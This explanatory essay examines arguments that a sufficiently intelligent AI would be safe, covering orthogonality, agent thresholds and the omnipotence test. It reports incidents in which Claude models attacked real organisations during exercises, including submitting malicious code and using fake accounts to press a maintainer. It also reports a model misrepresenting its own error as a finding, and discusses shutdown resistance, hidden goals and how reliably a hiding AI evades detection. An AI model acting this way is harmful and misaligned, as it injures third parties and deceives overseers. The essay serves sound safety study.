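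| Model | Evidence it called real during the incident | Evidence that separate copies called real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Research model | 31% | 66% |

The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the figures for the research model cover only a period when it was investigating whether the internet was real. But both models could recognize most of the evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. They had a task to finish, and believing in the simulation let them continue. Step 3 of the see-through reply is wrong in these cases if it means that a capable agent *will* see whatever it *can* see.

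Mythos 5 may have suspected more than it wrote. When Anthropic interrupted it with questions, it admitted possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when told that no operator would read them. Anthropic also found signs of unstated doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers them weak evidence.

Suspecting that its target might be real was not enough to stop Mythos 5. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Just before the model committed to its plan, these signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it continued in about 45 percent of runs either way. Telling the model outright that it was connected to the live internet did stop it from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to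 publish it.

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. The research model eventually recognized that its target was a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic reran the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

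A similar incident occurred in July 2026, when Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI that used simulated versions of the test, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The study found similar results in other companies' models.

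Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task in its four cases, so none of this was a treacherous turn. The incidents show that a model can be among the most capable of its time and still reason badly about whether its surroundings are real. Mythos 5 was worse in this respect than some weaker models, so the problem doesn't simply shrink as capability grows. Still, the incidents don't show that a superintelligence would make the same mistake, because a more capable agent might weigh evidence with less bias.

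Anthropic found that newer models did better in a simulated version of its most serious incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they realize they are being tested. Danaher's problem therefore arises in real systems, since both explanations predict good behavior in a recognizable simulation and repeating the simulation can't settle which is right.

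## Arguments that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be good or harmless

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulated incident, and some people expect this kind of improvement to continue by itself. In their view, intelligence makes an agent better behaved, or at least gives it reasons to leave people alone, so a superintelligence would be safer than the flawed systems that come before it. They give four main reasons:

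- It would understand what people meant by their instructions and would not make a stupid mistake in carrying them out.
- It would discover what is morally right and act on it.
- It would keep people because they are interesting or useful to trade with.
- It would treat people well in case something more powerful was judging it.

### Understanding what people meant

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install. He calls stories "self-refuting" if they involve, for example, a superintelligent AI that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. In his view, such stories require people who can design an all-powerful AI but don't test it before putting it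 in charge, and an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. The passage also appeared in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*.

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) strengthens the argument by asking what happens when the engineers object. The AI knows that its concepts are imprecise, that it had to cut its searches short, and that its design may contain errors, so the engineers' protest is good evidence that something has gone wrong. Loosemore finds it incredible that a superintelligence would answer "I don't care". He expects it to notice the contradiction and change itself to become safe.

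The usual reply is that an AI could understand us perfectly and still not care. A tax lawyer may know exactly what legislators meant by a law and use that knowledge to find a loophole. People evolved sexual desire because it led to children, yet people who know this still use contraception. Similarly, the engineers' protest shows that the AI's goal differs from the one they intended, but the AI would consider this a mistake only if its goal was to do what they intended.

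Pinker accepts the distinction behind this reply. Earlier in the same passage, he argues that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to conquer anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, an AI could be smart enough to interpret an instruction without wanting to follow it. Developers cannot wait for the AI to become smart enough to sort this out, because they have to give it goals while it is still weak, and those goals determine what it later does with its better understanding.

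Developers could require the AI to check its plans with them. Yudkowsky warns that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, since an AI that has to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anybody. They are describing different designs. An AI that tries to maximize approval has a reason to manipulate the people who approve, while an AI that reliably asks first does not manipulate them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* added that the scenarios are only illustrations. Developers can probably prevent any disaster that somebody has described, but can't expect to think of them all.

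The best evidence for optimism comes from language models. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stressed in 2023 that these models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding. This makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. For example, GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, following the purpose of the instruction rather than its wording. Yudkowsky worried about designs in which programmers write the goal separately from what the system knows about the world. By contrast, a language model's training teaches it both what people mean and how to respond helpfully, so understanding and caring may develop together.

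An AI can still take an action it judges harmful. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Loosemore contrasts rigidly logical AI with minds like ours, which weigh many loose constraints at once, and notes that there are about seven billion working examples of the second design and none of the first. But some of those seven billion people also knowingly harm others.

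### Discovering what is right

An AI that was indifferent to its makers' intentions might still care about morality. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence should be better than people at finding them, and it might then stop turning the world into paperclips for the same reason that a decent person would. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, identifies three claims that this argument needs:

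- Some things are objectively right or wrong.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what is right will do it.

Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis could hold even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, because an agent could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral facts. Or, if moral beliefs motivate but can be outweighed, the agent could have a stronger desire that overrides them. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday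 over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents *can* exist with almost any goal, except goals that are too complicated to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this must believe that there is some goal for which nobody could build an efficient machine, even if a whole society spent a million years trying. That is hard to believe, since AIXI, for instance, would pursue whatever reward its designers chose.

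But the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it counts against the view that a superintelligence *must* be good, but not against the view that it probably will be. Armstrong says that for developers the thesis is mainly a warning that they can't rely on high intelligence to produce good goals. Caplan (2016), an economist who is skeptical that AI will destroy humanity, readily agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice".

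Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes the more modest claim that a good superintelligence is likelier than Bostrom thinks. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Even "make paperclips" is too vague to program in full. Do staples count? Does a clip that is 20 nanometers long, or one that nobody can use because the people and the paper are gone?
2. The AI therefore has to learn the details of its goal. It can't test them against some deeper goal, because that would then be its real goal. Instead it looks for details that fit best with one another and with what it knows.
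3. Its plans depend on later versions and copies of itself, so it sees its goals as belonging to a whole line of agents.
4. Its designers are earlier members of that line. They wanted paperclips for holding paper, so the AI aims to make useful ones.
5. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's, so the AI ends up trying to reconcile everybody's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

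Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, which is close to what five steps would give if each had an 80 percent chance of holding. The fourth step seems the weakest, because an AI might see its designers' purposes as part of its history, with no bearing on what it should do now. Similarly, a daughter can know exactly why her parents wanted her to study law and still become a musician. Petersen concedes that his argument doesn't cover simple goals. If a programmer could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the AI would have no details to learn.

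Even an AI that discovered the moral truth and obeyed it might not be harmless. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. If so, a perfectly moral AI might replace us with something that produces more pleasure, because human brains are an inefficient way to turn matter into pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the AI uses the rest of the accessible universe to maximize pleasure.

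### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that pessimists about AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. When pessimists claim that a superintelligence would be out of human control, they imagine a mind like ours but more capable, which can step back from its task and see the wider situation. They also claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, but there "intelligence" means skill at reaching whatever goal an agent has. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but if the word changes meaning between the two, it doesn't follow that AI threatens humanity.

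Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent program that plays Go. Pessimists expect it to realize that it can't win if it is switched off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult who plays chess with a young child can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. If the program can think about enough beyond the game to be dangerous, they see no reason why it wouldn't also question its goal.

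Häggström answers that the program could consider such a thought without accepting it, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. Greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept that claim. Whether it agrees that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means causing suffering, the program can agree and carry on anyway, since it cares only about Go. If it wonders whether to adopt a different goal, it has to judge the change by its current goal, and it would usually win fewer games if it stopped caring about winning.

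There are exceptions, since changing a goal is sometimes the best way to achieve it. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximizer and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The maximizer accepts because doing so results in the most paperclips.

Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. Still, his account fits the chess example. The adult lets the child win because he already cares about the child, and stepping back from the game reminds him of it. Reflection could similarly remind an AI with several values of the ones it was neglecting, but a program with no goal beyond Go has no other values to be reminded of. An AI that has learned from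 human writing may be more like the adult than the Go program.

Müller and Cannon think a highly capable AI that never questions its goals could do great damage if people design or use it badly, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

### Worth keeping

In April 2023 Elon Musk announced plans for what he called a "maximum truth-seeking AI" (Fortune, 2023). He told Fox News that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (quoted in TheWrap). ForkLog's *Elon Musk unveils a truth-seeking alternative to ChatGPT* adds that he compared this to people's efforts to protect chimpanzees. The idea has some force, because humans and their societies are the most complicated things we know of, nothing could replace them, and a superintelligence could preserve them with a very small share of its resources.

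Musk was proposing a goal to build into an AI, not claiming that intelligence alone would protect us. But a curious AI could still harm people. It might learn more by experimenting on them than by leaving them alone, or it might keep a few thousand of them and cover the rest of the planet with telescopes. People protect chimpanzees, but they have also cut down much of the chimpanzees' forest and used them in medical experiments.

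An AI might also keep people as trading partners. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. For example:

| | Reports per day | Chairs per day | Cost of making one chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 reports |
| Person | 1 | 2 | half a report |

If the AI and the person swap one report for one chair, each gives up half as much as they would working alone, because the AI would have to forgo two reports to make a chair and the person would have to forgo two chairs to write a report.

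Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that comparative advantage shows that trading is better than having nothing to do with each other, but not that it is better than taking what the other side has. If the land and energy that support one person could run a second AI, the first AI could get 50 more chairs a day instead of the 2 the person makes. He points out that comparative advantage did not keep horses from being sent to glue factories once people had cars.

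Some optimists add that a superintelligence could easily be generous and leave Earth its sunlight, since the planet receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. Yudkowsky answers that $77 is about the same share of a $170 billion fortune, but you shouldn't expect a man with that fortune to give you $77. People do give such sums to strangers, though, so an AI might save humans if it had even a slight concern for them.

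Trade also protects people who can defend what they own, because robbing them then takes more resources than buying from them. This may well describe our relations with AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than we are. But a more capable AI needs fewer resources to take things by force. The argument therefore gets weaker as intelligence grows, but it would have to get stronger to show that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be harmless.

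### In case somebody is judging

However powerful an AI became, it might never be certain that nothing more powerful existed. It might be living in a simulation, or it might one day meet a stronger civilization that cared how it had treated its makers. Suppose that sparing the Earth means giving up one part in 2.2 billion of everything the AI could have, and that a judge who disapproved of its conduct would take everything. The AI then does better to spare the Earth if the chance of such a judge is above one in 2.2 billion. The same reasoning applies to an agent that isn't sure whether it is being tested.

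However, the AI also has to consider judges with other preferences. One might hate waste and punish the AI for leaving a whole planet to humans. The argument depends on how much more likely the kind judge is than the others, and the AI may have almost no evidence about that.

A related hope is that an AI's decision theory would lead it to be kind to people. Some decision theories recommend that agents cooperate with others that reason as they do, such as exact copies of themselves. Soares argued in 2022 that this would not make an AI kind to people. Such agents cooperate when the other side's cooperation depends on theirs, because that gets them more of what they want. People can't examine AIs well enough to help only those that will help them in return, so an AI gains nothing by being one that would. This could change if people, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, learned to check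 an AI's intentions reliably.

### Where the goals come from

Optimists and pessimists make the same inference. Both expect a capable AI to find out whatever bears on its goals and to act on it, but they assume different goals:

| What the AI works out | If it cares about people | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| What its instructions were meant to achieve | It does that | It learns how to look obedient |
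| What people consider wrong | It avoids doing it | It avoids getting caught |
| What people can offer it | It trades with them fairly | It trades until taking is cheaper |

Greater intelligence makes an AI more effective whether its goals are good or harmful. It changes which kind of goals the AI has only if something like the Moral Realism Tall Order is true.

Each side accuses the other of imagining an AI that is too human. Pinker says that human intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals because it evolved through competition, and that a designed AI need not have it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that stories about AI wanting to survive and seize resources reveal more about us than about language models. On the other side, Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not have any of the loyalty or concern for its reputation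 that we would expect in a social species.

Bostrom also describes two ways to predict an AI's goals without assuming that they follow from its intelligence. We can look at what its designers were trying to build, if they are competent, and we can expect human motives if the AI was copied from a human mind. Both apply in part to language models, which learn from human writing and are then trained further in how to behave.

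Häggström reports Armstrong's suggestion that AI systems that revise their own goals might settle on one of a moderate number of stable goals, each of which attracts systems that start out near it. This falls between the orthogonality thesis, under which such a system could settle on almost any goal, and the Moral Realism Tall Order, under which it could settle on only one. If Armstrong is right, developers would have some room for error, but they would still have to start the AI close enough to a good goal.

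### Do more capable models behave better?

If intelligence by itself improved conduct, more capable models should behave better even when developers put no extra work into safety. Comparisons between released models can't test this cleanly, because companies usually change a model's abilities and its safety training at the same time. A better test would give the same safety training to models of different abilities and compare their behavior. Existing comparisons don't show steady improvement either, since Mythos 5 reasoned worse than some weaker models about whether its surroundings were real.

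## Where the argument starts to apply

A model as capable as Mythos 5 can still be bad at recognizing real systems, so how intelligent an agent must be for the argument to apply may depend on what we want to predict. Yudkowsky's answer, on Arbital, is a list of "advanced agent properties" and the new problems to expect when an AI acquires each one.

Some of these properties have absolute thresholds, which don't depend on human ability. For example, an AI can learn that it runs on a computer with an off switch without being better than people at any task. Other thresholds are relative to humans, so they could rise if people became more capable, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

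| Property | Threshold | What to expect from an AI that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions by their consequences | Absolute | It uses instrumental strategies, such as acquiring resources, if they are among the actions it can search |
| Knows the main strategic facts about its situation | Absolute | If it also plans across many domains, it has a reason to resist shutdown |
| Models other agents' minds | Absolute | It may foresee that its programmers will get in its way, and hide things from them |
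| Searches options that people can't imagine | Relative | People can't prepare for everything it might do |
| Gains abilities faster than people can respond | Relative | Several new problems may arrive at once |
| Is efficient relative to human civilization | Relative | It anticipates any tactic that a human has thought of |
| Is far better than people at psychology or engineering | Relative | It could win a conflict from a very weak starting position |

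An AI need not acquire these properties in any particular order. Arbital suggests that, before it knows anything about internet security, an AI might roughly understand that its programmers can change its goals. It would then have a reason to escape but would not know how. An AI that could design proteins and use them to build molecular machines might have decisive power even if it were unremarkable at everything else. There is no single point at which an AI becomes dangerous, and developers may need to have solved each problem by the time an AI first acquires the corresponding property.

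The list identifies abilities more clearly than ways to measure them. For instance, many language models can say that somebody could switch them off, but that doesn't show whether they use this fact when they plan.

### Will powerful agents be strongly optimized?

Some predictions also depend on how an AI came to exist. The argument that capable agents become coherent applies only if something has strongly optimized them. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* claims that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been strongly optimized, and Yudkowsky gave this claim a probability of 75 percent.

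Yudkowsky offers two reasons, and the claim is false only if both fail. The practical ways of building a powerful agent tend to involve strong, general optimization, and a powerful agent would probably optimize itself. Both reasons could fail if developers got a powerful AI by running known algorithms on enormous computers, and then somehow stopped it from modifying itself or building other agents. Arbital describes stopping it as the harder part. If each reason had an independent 50 percent chance of failing, there would be a 25 percent chance that both failed. This matches Yudkowsky's figure, though he doesn't say he calculated it this way.

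"Optimized" is vague here, because the argument requires pressure that removes many kinds of waste, not just one. A route planner is highly optimized for finding short routes, but nobody expects it to have coherent preferences about anything else. Training puts strong pressure on language models, but that pressure may not be general enough, since the models' preferences are still inconsistent in some tests.

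An argument that relies on this claim is at least as uncertain as the claim itself. If the claim is 75 percent likely, and the argument also needs a premise that is 80 percent likely when the claim is true, the chance that both hold is 60 percent.

### Does solving hard problems bring dangerous goals?

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated a related question in an online chat that Soares moderated. Ngo expected AI systems to become far better than people at understanding the world before they became far better at seeking power. If so, they could help people make later systems safe. He argued that human brains evolved to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science, whereas developers can train a neural network mainly on science. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could already do many reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals.

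Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't easily learn to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He thought the same was true of solving hard problems and pursuing goals in the world. Even mathematicians pursue goals when they prove one result to help them prove another. Human brains evolved to make stone tools and deal with other people, yet they can also prove theorems. An AI that learned equally deep methods by proving theorems might likewise be able to manipulate people. He thought GPT-3 relied on a huge number of memorized shallow patterns, so it was not a counterexample.

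But he thought some hard problems were more dangerous than others. He thought it plausible that an AI could be superhuman at formal proofs without being much of an agent. Science worried him more, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. He also thought the danger depended on the AI's level of ability. He said an AI trained only on subjects like math would probably not destroy the world if it were as smart as a "village idiot", but he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level.

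Much of the dispute was about which abilities come together. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two tasks have in common will predictably overestimate how easy it is to get one ability without the other. Ngo answered that there is also an opposite bias, since people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that anything that could see could also hear. If both biases exist, we can't work out which way to correct our estimates just from knowing that we are ignorant.

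Ngo also described an AI that runs good experiments for a few days but loses track of what it is doing after a month, because nobody trained it to work for that long. Yudkowsky pointed to a language model that trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could handle about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold increase unsurprising, but neither knew how far such gains would extend.

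AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-3 in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent advances a computer-checkable proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. The systems that do such work have not tried to take over the world, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky had allowed that theorem-proving might be an exception. The cybersecurity incidents are more informative. Claude models broke into real organizations' systems to finish an exercise, which fits his expectation that skill at hard problems comes with persistent pursuit of goals. But Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, and Ngo had used "agency" to mean large-scale motivation that lasts a long time.

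### A more gradual picture

Yudkowsky expected less than five years to pass between AI of roughly human ability and AI that would destroy the world if somebody gave it more computing power. Christiano expects more gradual progress, and doubts that safety becomes a different problem once an AI has no weaknesses left. He doesn't expect AI systems to design new ones that are hugely different in power without noticing the difference. On this view, whatever opposes an AI grows stronger along with it, and a prediction such as "it will evade oversight" might become slightly more accurate each year without ever becoming certain.

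Christiano and Yudkowsky also reason about the future differently. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), Christiano compared his method to drawing random samples of how things might go. He thought Yudkowsky relied on strong regularities that should hold in every possible future. For example, Yudkowsky might call a future improbable if AI does superb science in it but wants nothing, because that breaks one of his regularities. Someone who doubts that the regularity holds would see this future as one of many possible ones, each unlikely in its details.

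Another participant replied that people who consider many possibilities at once can overlook conflicts between them, like someone who claims to picture a number that is both odd and even. They can check for such conflicts by describing at least one hopeful future in detail. That is a reasonable request, and pessimists should meet it too. But a consistent story shows only that a future is possible, and Christiano's future is safe only if people or AI systems actually notice when one system pulls ahead.

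### "It wasn't intelligent enough"

Critics complain that limit arguments can't be proved wrong, because a defender can always say that the AI wasn't intelligent enough. That reply is sometimes valid. Heating water to 80 degrees Celsius and seeing no bubbles doesn't refute the claim that water boils when it is hot enough. But we can test the claim about water, because we can say at what temperature it boils.

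In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky compared people who keep proposing new ways around his argument to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who answer every refutation with a more complicated design. The laws of thermodynamics rule out such machines, whatever their design. Scientists trust these laws because they have made precise predictions about many real engines, but the claim that deep problem-solving brings dangerous goals has no comparable record.

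Even a forecast about a specific system can be too vague to test. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he suspected "Stack More Layers alone", meaning just making neural networks larger, would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true artificial general intelligence. GPT-6 now exists, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to advances in reinforcement learning and other research as well as pretraining. The model therefore can't show what larger networks alone would have achieved, and people could disagree about what counts as a "true" artificial general intelligence.

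To make a limit argument testable, its defender should name an ability, state a level, and predict a behavior before anyone looks for it. For example:

If an AI correctly answers at least 95 percent of questions about its own hardware and off switch, and can complete week-long projects that combine programming with persuading people, then in at least 20 of 100 trials it will try to delay a shutdown that would interrupt such a project.

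If the AI meets both conditions and tries to delay shutdown in only two trials, the prediction was wrong. The defender can propose a higher level, but that is a new claim, and the failure should count against it. Imagine someone who thinks the behavior is equally likely to begin at any of four levels of ability, with a probability of 20 percent each, and that there is a 20 percent chance it never begins:

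| Levels passed without the behavior | Probability that it never begins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 100% |

A person who names no levels can stay at 20 percent forever. The table assumes the AI behaves naturally during the trials, so its good behavior should count for less if it might have known it was being tested.

People also have to be able to measure the ability before the behavior appears. According to Arbital, if a program is building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, it doesn't matter whether anyone calls the program intelligent. This is a good answer to a quibble about words, but by then it would be too late to test a forecast. Nobody should directly test the most frightening predictions, such as that an AI would win a war against humanity, but their defenders can predict behavior in weaker systems that would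 be surprising if the larger argument were wrong.

### The omnipotence test

Reasoning about a limit can also be useful when nobody expects an AI to reach it. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If they expect the AI would then do something terrible, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such power.

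The article compares this to a rocket program that would crash if four planets lined up. Even if the next such alignment were a century away, NASA's engineers would conclude that the program was handling some general case badly, and fix it. Similarly, if only ignorance or weakness stops an AI from hurting people, its developers have written a program that would do so if it could. They are also relying on their own estimate of what it can do, which could be too low.

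A plan for developers to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button fails the test, because a gain could come faster than they can react. A design would pass if the AI itself paused whenever it acquired a new ability and waited for somebody to approve its use. An AI that may do only what its users have approved is also safer than one with a list of forbidden actions, because new abilities give it options that nobody thought to forbid. Developers can still add barriers based on what they think the AI can do, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defense.

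The paperclip AI that stops when another paperclip isn't worth the effort fails this test, because with unlimited power, making another would take no effort. The coffee robot fails too if it leaves its off switch alone only because disabling it takes time.

Such caution takes time. An AI that gained a new ability after every hour of work, and then waited a day for approval, would spend 96 percent of its time waiting. Customers might prefer a competitor's less careful system. Christiano, commenting on the article, asked whether an AI made of many parts would have to stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the others didn't. He called this ambitious and doubted it was worth the effort, because he thought that such differences were unlikely and that developers could say fairly precisely how large a difference was safe. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too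 far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down. This is a weaker requirement than good behavior at any level of power, but developers would still have to build a working detector.

The omnipotence test can also miss dangers that arise only when an AI's knowledge or power is limited, so passing it is not enough to show that an AI is safe. A very capable AI that was slightly unsure whether it had made its million paperclips might count them forever, while an omniscient AI would be certain and have no reason to keep counting. Mythos 5 mistook a real company for a simulated one, which it would not have done if it were omniscient.

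It can be a sensible standard even though no AI will ever be omnipotent. It makes no prediction, so the objection that limit arguments are unfalsifiable doesn't apply to it. We can judge it by how many failures it prevents and what we give up to follow it, as we would judge a rule that bridges must hold several times their expected load.

### Which thresholds have current systems passed?

By some measures, AI systems have reached very high thresholds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 percent on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. But Kelly and colleagues at Google argue that most benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show how often it fails at easy things.

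They wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variations on each. They gave every version to each of 18 models six times. They used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times out of 16 |
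|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly at random, it would get 16 out of 16 only about 70 percent of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). It does better because it gets a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right. Across all models, mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of wrong answers, and thinking longer helped much less with these than with text. When Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 4 Carbon think less, its 16-out-of-16 score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on math and symbol tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision.

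These figures don't show that people are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks. People who tried the original version of each question got 90.8 percent right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether people could do it 16 times.

Real work is harder for the models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an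 important finding about the models. But Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that these newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees. They have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capabilities, so even a top score on a general scale doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Their predecessors also had different strengths. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 at mathematics but trailed it in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

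Current systems have passed some of the thresholds on Yudkowsky's list but not others. They can identify themselves as computer programs, and in the cybersecurity incidents they planned through several steps to reach a goal. In mathematics they find proofs that people had not thought of. But they are not efficient relative to humans. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, so anyone who has seen the results can predict an error. The paperclip inference therefore doesn't apply to these models.

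How much unreliability matters depends on what an AI is trying to do. If an attack on a computer network works 5 percent of the time, and failures are independent and alert nobody, then 100 attempts have a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once. When an AI is hiding a goal, however, a single slip can reveal it. An AI that avoids giving itself away in 99.9 percent of conversations has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a slip. At 99.99 percent, the chance rises to 90 percent. An AI could therefore be reliable enough to break into computers long before it was reliable enough to carry out a treacherous turn.
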